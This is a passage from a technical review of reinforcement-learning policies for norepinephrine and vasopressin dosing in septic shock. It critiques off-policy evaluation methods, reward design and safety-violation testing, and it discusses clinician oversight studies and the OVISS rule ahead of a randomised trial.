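| Raise, hold | 100 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
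| Hold, raise | 100 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise, raise | 100 | 40 | 4 | 2 |

Under clinicians' dosing, 60% of patients survive. Under the policy, 40% would survive, and weighting by the product gives exactly that figure. Weighting by the average gives 65%, because half the total weight comes from patients who had only one increase. Weighting by the average therefore makes the policy look better than clinicians' dosing, although the policy would lead to more deaths.

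Single-step ratios can give a correct answer, but only with a further correction. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) show that the average reward per step under a new policy is

$$R_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_c(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}\; r(s,a)\right]$$

where the average runs over recorded steps, *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) is how often patients would be in state *s* under the new policy, and *d*<sub>c</sub>(*s*) is how often they were under clinicians. The extra ratio corrects for states that earlier doses would have made more or less common.

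Liu and colleagues illustrate this with states arranged in a circle. One policy moves clockwise with a certain probability, and the other moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Both visit every state equally often, so the extra ratio is 1 and the single-step ratio is enough. The product of ratios, however, becomes highly variable on long records. In other problems the extra ratio has to be estimated. Their method looks for values that make the corrected number of visits to each state equal the corrected number of moves into it.

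Norepinephrine dosing has no such symmetry. Clinicians gave vasopressin in 38.8% of decisions, while the ten-bin policy recommended it in 92.3%. If the policy treated patients at that rate, states with vasopressin already running would be about 2.4 times as common as in the records, and states without it about an eighth as common. Zou and colleagues' estimator lacks the ratio in Liu and colleagues' formula that accounts for this shift. It also differs from that formula by applying its weights to the outcomes of whole stays.

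The weights have another weakness that affects the continuous policy most. Zou and colleagues take each policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose from a fitted softmax model, which turns scores for a list of options into probabilities that add up to 1. A continuous dose is not on a list, and they do not explain how they included it in the model.

The ranking could change depending on how the evaluators compared continuous recommendations with recorded doses. If they sorted continuous doses into ten bins, a recommendation of 0.149 µg/kg/min would count as disagreeing with a recorded dose of 0.151 but agreeing with one of 0.101. If they used probability densities, the weights would depend on the spread of the fitted distribution around the recommended dose. Part of the 22.66-point difference between ten bins and continuous dosing may come from the method they used.

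### Q-values from the model that chose the doses

Zou and colleagues also report what they call fitted Q-evaluation. They took Q-values from the network that had selected the doses, once for its own choices and once for those of clinicians, instead of training a new model for the policy under evaluation.

This comparison favours the policy by design. A binned policy picks the combination with the highest Q-value, so its choice can never score below the clinician's on the same network, however wrong the network is. If the Q-values were pure noise with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 2, 6, 10 and 20 combinations would score higher than the clinician's choice by an average of 0.56σ, 1.27σ, 1.54σ and 1.87σ. The reported gains for the corresponding policies (vasopressin-only, 3 bins, 5 bins and 10 bins) rise in the same order, at 0.028, 0.127, 0.265 and 0.309, so having more options could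 explain at least part of the pattern.

The October abstract, which is still in the workshop's listing, gave as its headline result an improvement of "over 15% in survival improvement probability", based on these Q-values. Zou and colleagues calculated this by fitting a normal distribution to the Q-values of the policy's choices, finding the share above the clinicians' average and subtracting 50%. The policy with steps up to 0.2 scored 25.1%, meaning that 75.1% of its fitted distribution lay above that average. This does not show that 25% more patients would survive, or that survival would improve at all.

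On this measure, ten bins and continuous dosing are nearly equal, at 6.4% and 6.3%. The large advantage for bins appears only in estimates on the OVISS scale. The two analyses therefore conflict on the study's main question, and each has a serious flaw.

### One seed and a penalty of zero

Zou and colleagues set the conservative penalty to zero for their main results, so their only protection against overestimates was using the lower of two Q-values. Even the largest penalty they tried, 0.01, was weak. If clinicians gave a dose in 5% of similar states and it had a 50% share in the penalty's softmax, this penalty would lower its Q-value by about 0.05, when survival is worth 10.

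They chose the penalty for each model on validation data. For every non-recurrent model, the selected penalty also gave the largest reported Q-value gain. If they used that gain to select the penalty, the procedure would favour whichever penalty made the model overestimate the value of its own choices most. The selected policies also differed in how strongly they were penalised, since the continuous policy kept a penalty of 0.01 while the ten-bin policy had none.

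The stepwise results show how erratic the training was. The table gives the share of decisions with vasopressin.

| Penalty α | Steps up to 0.1 | Steps up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 97.3% |
| 0.0001 | 12.4% | 31.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| 0.01 | 45.9% | 38.7% |

A stronger penalty should move a policy's vasopressin use towards the clinicians' 38.8%. Here, it jumps up and down, in one case from 12.4% to 82.9%. Zou and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of the network's random starting weights. There is good reason to suspect the seed, because *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that the policy from a deep Q-learning method for fluids and vasopressors in sepsis changed significantly with the seed, as well as with the reward, the inputs and the time step. If another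 seed can move vasopressin use by 50 percentage points, differences between action spaces tested with one seed each could largely be due to chance.

### The case for bins and steps

Zou and colleagues argue that clinicians will trust binned and stepwise doses more than continuous ones, because a model loses credibility when it proposes an adjustment as small as 0.01 mg. The unit is probably a mistake, since 0.01 mg per minute is 10 µg/min, a full starting dose on the norepinephrine label. If they meant 0.01 µg/kg/min, the example weakens their argument, because nurses in the Japanese weaning study made changes of about that size.

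A policy trained on continuous doses can still give a readable dose if software rounds its output to the nearest 0.05 µg/kg/min before showing it. This rounding changes the dose by at most 0.025 µg/kg/min, which is also the largest rounding error with ten bins.

They also argue that bins and steps fit existing protocols, which use discrete thresholds. This is convincing for the design of steps, because staff do adjust the pump from its current rate. It is less convincing for the trained policies. The guidelines suggest vasopressin for patients on escalating doses of norepinephrine, and a policy that gives it in more than 90% of decisions does not reserve it for those patients. The revised abstract still describes the methods as "aligning with established clinical protocols".

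Their last argument is that a short list of actions is easier to learn from than a continuous range. This is plausible, but for a single drug, a fine grid would make a continuous range just as easy to search. The study did not test a grid, so we can't tell how much binning helped and how much searching with 50 random doses hurt the continuous method.

### A comparison that would measure safety

The study does not report how often a policy recommended unsafe doses, such as raising norepinephrine when a patient's blood pressure was already high or cutting it during shock. It also does not report the size of the jumps between consecutive recommendations, where stepwise dosing should have its clearest advantage over binned dosing. The rewards penalise drug use in general but have no term for ischaemia or an abnormal heart rhythm, so a policy with a higher estimated value could make more dangerous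 recommendations.

A better comparison would start with four policies: one continuous, one continuous with its output rounded to 0.05, one with ten bins and one with steps of 0.05. The rounded policy is important because, if it does as well as the ten-bin policy, the benefit comes from showing clinicians round doses and not from training on bins. All four should include a zero dose, a maximum dose high enough for severe shock and the same vasopressin choice.

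The policies also have to be restrained to a comparable degree. The same α affects 20 combinations and a continuous range differently, so using it for every policy would not be a fair test. Researchers could instead tune each policy until its recommendations differ from clinicians' doses by the same average amount in µg/kg/min, and then compare the kinds of differences that remain.

Sun and Tang provide a usable template for the rest. In their comparison of time steps, they kept only the stays that every version of the data could include, ran the same training procedure on each version and used five random seeds. They also gave every policy probabilities by one rule. The policy follows its own recommendation 90% of the time and the estimated clinician policy otherwise:

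$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = 0.9\cdot\mathbb{1}\{a=a^*\} + 0.1\,\hat\pi_c(a\mid s)$$

where *a*\* is the recommended action. If clinicians chose the recommended action 40% of the time, a matching decision has a ratio of 2.35 and any other decision a ratio of 0.1. One disagreement then shrinks a patient's weight without removing the patient, and the ratios can still be multiplied. The cost is that the estimate describes the softened policy. For continuous doses, the evaluators would first have to map all four policies' recommendations to one common set of narrow dose intervals.

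The safety counts need definitions that clinicians fix before anyone sees the results. Reasonable candidates include:

- raising norepinephrine by 0.05 µg/kg/min or more when MAP is above 80 mmHg
- lowering it by 0.05 or more when MAP is below 60 mmHg
- changing it by more than 0.2 within an hour when MAP is stable
- stopping it abruptly from a dose above 0.1

The software must convert each recommendation to a dose before counting dose changes. If a patient on 0.02 µg/kg/min is in the lowest of three bins and the policy recommends the same bin, giving the dose at the bin's centre, 0.083 µg/kg/min, would raise the pump rate to about four times its current value.

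Unsafe recommendations may be rare, so the test set has to be large. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 decisions from 2 in 1,000 with 80% power, a study would need about 23,500 independent decisions for each policy. Decisions from the same patient are not independent, which raises the number. Researchers should therefore report how many patients the unsafe recommendations came from, and how the counts varied between seeds.

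Researchers can use hospital records to find when a policy would recommend such a dose, but not to learn what the dose would have done. A simulator can fill part of that gap. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* includes one with a continuous vasopressor rate and a delay between a change in dose and its effect on pressure. Researchers could let a known dosing rule treat simulated patients, train all four policies on the resulting records, and then run each policy in the simulator. They could also check whether the estimators rank the policies correctly, because the policies' true values would be known.

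The benchmark's reward would not be enough for this purpose. It gives a full point for a MAP between 65 and 80 mmHg and gradually less outside that range. A MAP of 55 still earns 0.36 before the penalties for vasopressor use and lactate, so a policy could leave patients at that level for hours and keep a positive score. The comparison should therefore separately count the hours a patient spends with a MAP below 60 and the hours on a high dose with a MAP above target.

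## Testing for unsafe recommendations before clinical use

A policy with a high estimated value can still recommend doses that would obviously harm some patients. To find such recommendations, researchers work with clinicians to list the hazards, turn each one into a rule about the patient's state and the dose, and count how often the policy and the clinicians break the rules. They then inspect individual cases and repeat the test on another hospital's data.

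### From hazards to rules

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted a method from the chemical industry to identify hazards. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the treatment process, asking what would happen if someone omitted a step or did it unnecessarily, late or wrongly. They found six vasopressor hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose and a delay.

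The team then listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, only five of which concern the model's design and training. The others include a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error and data entered for the wrong patient, so testing the policy alone covers only part of the risk.

The rules below show how four hazards might look once written down. Their thresholds are illustrations and not clinical advice.

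| Hazard | Illustrative rule | When breaking it may be right |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the drug | No vasopressor with MAP below 55 mmHg | The patient is receiving comfort care only |
| Raising it at high pressure | Any increase with MAP above 85 mmHg | A brain injury calls for a higher target |
| Abrupt change | More than 0.2 µg/kg/min within an hour | Blood pressure has suddenly collapsed |
| Failure to wean | No reduction after four hours with MAP above 80 mmHg and normal lactate | Pressure fell sharply at the last reduction |

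Because of these exceptions, a violation is a reason to examine the case and does not prove an error.

Evaluators applying the abrupt-change rule also need to compare each recommendation with the dose already running. If a policy recommends 0.30 every hour while clinicians leave the drug off, its recommendation never changes, but following it at any point would raise the infusion from 0 to 0.30.

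### Counting violations by the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician against four rules on MIMIC-III data. Two of the rules use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

| Unsafe decision | Data points at risk | Clinicians' violations |
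|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/h of fluid, with MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min, with MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low MAP and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| More than 240 mL/h of fluid, with normal MAP, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

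Overall, clinicians made an unsafe decision at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician did so at 20,079, about 7% fewer. The difference was statistically significant for every rule except the third, but the test treated data points as independent even though each patient contributed many.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision in the records. They chose this figure by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians.

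This total is a poor measure of overdosing, because nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' violations were of the first rule. That rule is also easy to satisfy, since any vasopressor dose above zero counts as treatment. A dose of 0.01 µg/kg/min for a patient with a MAP of 45 mmHg would pass, and the retrained policy recommended more low doses.

Most violations remained after retraining, possibly because the AI Clinician gives the same recommendation to every patient in a group of similar states, and a group can include patients on both sides of a threshold. A separate check on each patient's final dose would catch these cases. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, Jia had identified the lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential hazard.

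Festor and colleagues argue that the policy became safer with little loss of performance. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was 0. If survival still scored 100 and death −100, as in the original system, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. An estimate this implausible can't show how much the penalty reduced performance.

Some of the clinicians' rule violations are not mistakes. Patients left with untreated low blood pressure tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data, and that clinicians sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage. A policy could therefore break the rules less often than clinicians without being safer.

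In a later study, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied rules based on the same work to 725 MIMIC-IV stays and found the opposite ranking. They compared clinicians and earlier policies with SepsisAgent, a language model they trained to consult a patient simulator before choosing a dose.

| Policy | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
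|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| AI Clinician | 0.53% | 2.34% |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.67% | 1.01% |
| SepsisAgent | 0.08% | 0.14% |

Here, the AI Clinician overdosed about 12 times as often as clinicians. The studies differ in their data and in the details of their rules, so a claim that a policy is "safer than clinicians" may hold only for one dataset and one set of rules. SepsisAgent's advantage on overdosing is also small in absolute terms. Each stay had at most 18 four-hour decisions, so 0.14% and 0.19% are no more than about 18 and 25 decisions across all stays.

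### Sudden changes that bins can hide

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for the largest possible jump between five vasopressor dose levels, with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. Moving from the lowest level to the highest in one four-hour step would raise an 80 kg patient's infusion by 63 µg/min.

Of 2,160 test patients, 2.6% had a jump of this size, up or down, under clinicians and 35% under a learned policy. The researchers then added the change from the previous dose to the model's inputs and penalized jumps above 0.75. The policy's share fell to 7.9%, still three times the clinicians' rate. Its overall use of vasopressors also fell, from 38% of decisions to 24%, which alone would reduce the number of jumps.

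A jump from the second level to the highest is 0.746, just under the 0.75 threshold, so it incurs no penalty and isn't counted. Representing each level by its median causes further errors. The top level runs from 0.45 to 1.005, so a real increase from one end to the other counts as no change. An increase from 0.44 to 0.46 crosses into the top level and counts as 0.516.

Evaluators should convert each recommended bin to a dose, and they should check the recorded doses before binning them. If clinicians can choose any dose within the recommended bin, evaluators should also check both ends of it.

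### Tracing strange advice to its source

Researchers can count how often a policy breaks a rule, but they have to look at individual patients to find out why. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and selected cases where it either recommended much more treatment than clinicians usually gave or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then compared each patient's notes with the course the model predicted if its own policy were followed.

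One patient was recovering well from heart surgery and went home five days after the operation. The policy recommended restarting treatment with 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Clinicians had chosen this treatment in only six of the 632 training records in the same state, and all six patients survived. They had chosen the most common option, a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 13 of those patients died.

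The model therefore ranked a treatment with a survival rate of 100% above one with a rate of 92%. But if six patients each had a 92% chance of survival, all six would survive about 60% of the time, so the six records are very weak evidence that the first treatment is better. The AI Clinician's rule excluded actions taken fewer than five times, and this one, taken six times, only just passed.

The policy often recommended actions that clinicians had rarely chosen. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, clinicians had chosen it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. They usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, with a large dose in 49. These 100 states made up 26% of the training data.

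Ji and colleagues also found that, among the model's simulated stays in which the patient survived to discharge, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of real stays. They suggest that the way time is coded partly explains this. The data record the highest dose in each four-hour window, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last window appears to leave while receiving it. The data preparation also cuts long stays off after 20 steps and attaches the eventual outcome, as if the patient had left at that point.

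The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died. All five simulated courses ended in survival, although no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have treated the cancer. A rule about blood pressure would not have revealed this error.

### Vasopressors for dying patients

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained policies on hourly MIMIC-III data with three levels each of fluid and vasopressor. In the hours before death, the policies consistently recommended vasopressors. Clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours.

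The policies might have learned this because the researchers trained them on states close to death more often than those states occur in the data. But the pattern remained without this oversampling, with a different algorithm, and when a group of models had to agree before recommending the drug. These checks make it unlikely that one method caused the pattern, but they do not rule out a bias in the data, because every model learned from the same records.

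Nanayakkara and colleagues point to decisions by families and doctors to stop treatment, which the data did not include. Such decisions fit the steep fall in the last ten hours. They could also have led the policies to associate withholding vasopressors with death.

Clinicians may also have undertreated some of these patients. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that more frequent vasopressors could help, but do not claim that doctors acted wrongly. Their models became less certain as patients approached death, because such states are rare and vary widely. Withdrawal of treatment seems the best explanation for the final hours, but it explains the earlier gap less well. Repeating the analysis without the hours after a documented decision to limit treatment would help distinguish undertreatment from withdrawal.

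### What evaluators can check in each action space

A policy with ten norepinephrine bins and vasopressin on or off has 20 actions. For any patient, software can list all 20 with their Q-values, how often clinicians chose them and which rules they break. The AI Clinician is even easier to inspect, because clinicians could read its recommendations for all 750 states. But each state is a group of patients, and a recommendation that suits the typical patient in the group may be unsafe for another.

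With continuous dosing, checking the recommended dose is just as simple, but finding other doses that the model scores almost as highly requires searching the range. A search at intervals of 0.01 µg/kg/min can miss a narrow peak in the scores between two tested doses. If the policy samples candidate doses at random, evaluators must also run it several times on the same patient.

Testers should then change the patient's measurements slightly. Suppose a policy recommends a dose of 0.12 at a MAP of 66 and 0.34 at a MAP of 65, with everything else unchanged. Both doses may follow the rules, but ordinary variation in blood pressure could make the recommendation swing by 0.22 between readings. Binned policies need this test too, since a small change in a measurement can move the recommendation to a distant bin.

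Testing selected values doesn't show what doses are recommended between them. If the designer can guarantee that the dose never changes by more than 0.02 for each 1 mmHg of MAP, then testing every 2 mmHg determines every dose in between to within 0.02. An ordinary neural network has no such guarantee. The test also covers only the measurements that the evaluators vary.

### What zero violations can prove

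If a policy breaks a rule with probability *p* in each independent case, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If testing finds no unsafe recommendations in 3,000 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the upper 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three. A unit with 20 patients on norepinephrine and hourly decisions makes 480 decisions a day, so at that rate it could see an unsafe recommendation about every two days.

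Hourly records from one patient are not independent, which weakens the result. If 3,000 records come from 60 patients with 50 hours each, and violations within a patient have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of cases is

$$\frac{3000}{1 + (50-1)\times 0.2} \approx 278$$

and the rate could be as high as 1 in 93. When there are no violations, the data cannot reveal this correlation, so evaluators have to assume a value.

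Only cases where the policy could break the rule should count. MAP was below 55 at about 3% of Festor and colleagues' data points, so collecting 3,000 such cases would take about 100,000 data points. Allowing for repeated records from the same patients would require far more.

The violation counts and case inspections described here all used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, which come from the same Boston hospital. Data from another hospital would add different patients and treatment practices. Before testing a policy on such data, researchers should count the violations by that hospital's clinicians. A large difference from the Boston clinicians may reflect different patients, but it could also mean that the new data express norepinephrine doses as the salt instead of the base.

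### What patient simulators add

A policy that raises the dose slightly too much each hour may look harmless when tested on patient records, because each new state reflects the dose the clinician gave. A simulator applies the policy's own doses, so the excess builds up over time.

Few researchers have tested their policies in a simulator. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records and two used a simulator. Regulators accept a simulator for diabetes, but in 2022 Festor and colleagues noted that sepsis had no high-performance equivalent.

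The cardiovascular model that Nanayakkara and colleagues used to estimate hidden aspects of a patient's condition shows how simple the physiology can be. It calculates MAP from the volume of blood per heartbeat (SV, in mL), the heart rate (F, in beats per minute) and the resistance of the vessels (R):

$$\text{MAP} = \frac{SV \times F \times R}{60}$$

With 60 mL per beat, 100 beats per minute and a resistance of 0.55, mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 55 mmHg. If norepinephrine raises the resistance by 20% and nothing else changes, MAP rises to 66 mmHg. A simulator built on this equation could show that a policy overshoots its MAP target, but not that it causes tissue death in the fingers or an abnormal heart rhythm, because the equation includes neither. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest more detailed models for simulated trials.

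Safety tests are also limited by the safety measure they use. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* adds a safety penalty when MAP exceeds 85 mmHg, reaching 1 point at 95 mmHg and a maximum of 2 at 105 mmHg. It has no penalty for low MAP itself, so a policy that leaves MAP at 50 mmHg is penalized only if lactate rises, urine output falls or blood oxygen drops.

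Simulators learned from records can also get the physiology wrong. In Ji and colleagues' reconstruction of the AI Clinician, simulated patients received a vasopressor but their blood pressure barely changed over the next four hours, although the real drug acts within half an hour. When Wu and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash access to their simulator, the model's rate of extreme underdosing rose from 1.19% to 1.90%. Before using a simulator as a safety test, researchers should check that it responds correctly to simple changes in dose.

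### Whether clinicians catch unsafe advice

Most designers expect a clinician to review each recommendation, so researchers have tested how well this review works. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, patient charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses before and after seeing advice that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six patients.

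The physicians said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% given for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts cases where the physician only asked for a senior opinion. They would not have stopped about 13 of the unsafe recommendations, and for about six of those they would not have asked for a senior opinion either.

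Physicians changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians would normally give, so even partly following the advice could produce a larger change. Two junior doctors each changed their minds and accepted unsafe advice in one case after the nurse argued against their decision.

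The screen also explained each recommendation, for example by showing which measurements had influenced it most. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more at the explanations. This is a reason to doubt that explanations alone will help clinicians catch errors.

The 83% may be too high for real wards. A third of the advice was unsafe, most of it involved extreme doses, and the physicians had no time pressure. A physician who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations may be less alert to a bad one. On the other hand, some physicians may have disagreed that the advice was unsafe. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when doctors piloted the cases.

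Less extreme errors are harder to judge. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on clinicians' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave its advice on six complex decisions to 228 American critical care physicians. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. The physicians corrected much of the poor advice, but more than 40% of their decisions were still not optimal.

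## From retrospective results to trials with patients

No patient received a drug in those experiments. The evidence closest to clinical practice concerns when to start vasopressin. Patients whose care matched OVISS, a learned rule for when to start it, died less often, but starting it earlier did not improve survival in a randomised trial.

### One decision an hour

Kalimouttou and colleagues built OVISS from the records of 14,453 adults with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine at 232 American hospitals. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and kept 628 others from the same hospitals for an internal check. The remaining 10,217 came from MIMIC-IV, eICU and 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania.

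The records run in hourly steps from one hour after the onset of shock until the patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. At each step, the rule determines only whether to start vasopressin, not the dose of either drug or when to stop. This binary choice avoids the rounding errors and sudden jumps of a norepinephrine policy, and the maximum in the Bellman equation covers only two Q-values.

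The learning method, fitted Q-iteration, works like fitted Q-evaluation but uses the higher of the two Q-values in the next state. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 critical appraisal, objects that the procedure does not penalise choices that clinicians never made in a given state.

Even when the only choice is whether to start vasopressin, the data may contain few examples of one option. Clinicians gave vasopressin to 908 of the 3,608 training patients. If the patients' records averaged 24 hours, clinicians would have started it in only about one of every 95 recorded hours.

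### What the reward favours

The Bottom Line lists the points that the rule learned to maximise.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP recovers to 65 mmHg or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

When only survival and death count towards the score, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. The Bottom Line uses this example to question the reward values. With the study's discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the patient who dies scores higher than the one who recovers, at 22.8 against 21.4.

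The reward also favours vasopressin for reasons unrelated to recovery. Suppose a patient on norepinephrine at 0.12 µg/kg/min starts vasopressin, and the nurse can then lower norepinephrine to 0.10 at the same blood pressure. The lower dose earns 1 point. It also lowers the original SOFA score, which ignores vasopressin, by a point, and this earns 3 more. If the software checks every hour whether the SOFA score has fallen, the same drop can earn those 3 points for up to six consecutive hours, and the total of 18 nearly offsets the penalty for a death.

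None of the terms in the OVISS reward penalises ischaemia or an abnormal heart rhythm. In de Nadal's study, atrial fibrillation developed in 47.4% of patients who started vasopressin below a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min, compared with 13.2% of those whose clinicians withheld vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses. This comparison covers only 57 patients and de Nadal treats it as exploratory, but a rule trained on the OVISS reward could not learn from such harm unless it also affected survival or another measure in the reward.

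### Vasopressin for 87% of patients

The rule recommended vasopressin far more often than clinicians gave it in all three external datasets.

| Dataset | Patients | Received vasopressin | Rule recommended it | Norepinephrine at clinicians' start | Norepinephrine at rule's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 47% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pennsylvania | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
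| All | 10,217 | 31% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The doses are medians in µg/kg/min. The rule also started vasopressin at a lower median SOFA score (7 against 9) and lactate (2.5 against 3.6 mmol/L), and slightly sooner after the onset of shock (4 hours against 5).

These medians describe different groups of patients. The clinicians' 0.37 comes from the 31% to whom they gave vasopressin, while the rule's 0.20 includes many milder cases that never needed much norepinephrine. The rule therefore does not necessarily start vasopressin at about half the norepinephrine dose in the same patient. Clinicians in the California hospitals that supplied the training data started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14, so part of the rule's apparent improvement on clinicians elsewhere may reflect California practice.

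### How strong the mortality result is

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours when clinicians' choices matched the rule with hours when they did not, weighting the records to adjust for measured differences between patients. A match was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were less than half as high (0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), while the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher mortality than clinicians' own decisions.

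Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule, by 31 points of reward (interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. The Bottom Line notes that the rule often disagreed with clinicians, so few decisions matched and those that did had very large weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights in the mortality analysis. The Bottom Line asks how many weights reached the cap, because capping biases the estimate.

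An hour also counts as a match when the rule does not recommend vasopressin and the clinician does not give it, so the odds ratio is not a direct measure of starting vasopressin at the recommended time. Clinicians gave the drug to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but only 338 of them, or 3.3% of all the external patients, started in the recommended hour.

The result also weakened when the analysis changed:

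- With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).
- With two-hour steps, the association was no longer significant.
- With equal weights for the parts of the reward, it was not significant either.
- After adjustment for hospital and unit characteristics in the Pennsylvania data, it was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

Longer time steps can distort the order of events, so the loss of significance with two-hour steps is not clear evidence against the rule. The dependence on the reward is more worrying, because its original weights have no obvious clinical basis.

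Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding by testing whether a match predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. A match should not predict this, and they found no significant association (1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is a weak test for confounding by indication, because sicker patients are more likely to die but no more likely to die in an odd-numbered block. The test could therefore find no association even if severity explained the whole result.

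They also tested starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, a strategy they expected to have no effect. It was not associated with lower mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). If the OVISS association is causal, the benefit must therefore depend on choosing the right moment for each patient.

Other observational studies had reported results similar to those of OVISS. White (2024) found lower hospital mortality with early vasopressin in septic shock. In de Nadal's hospital, 30.6% of patients died when clinicians followed a protocol that started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25, compared with 52.6% when they did not. Departing from the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death after adjustment (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85). This protocol was not learned by an algorithm. Clinicians may depart from any plan more often when a patient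 is unusual or deteriorating, which would make both protocols and learned rules look effective.

Clinicians disagreed about OVISS. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, a specialist at Cottage Health concludes that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts at much lower norepinephrine doses. Lesnick's summary for JournalFeed calls the study "interesting but not practice-changing". Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

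### A randomised trial of two thresholds

Intermountain Health, an American hospital group, ran such a trial of when to start vasopressin, though it did not test the learned rule. The trial, VASSPR, took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to July 2025, and Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. One strategy was to add vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min in norepinephrine equivalents, and the other was to wait until it reached 0.4 (8 and 32 µg/min for the 80 kg patient). The vasopressin dose was fixed at 0.03 units per minute in both groups.

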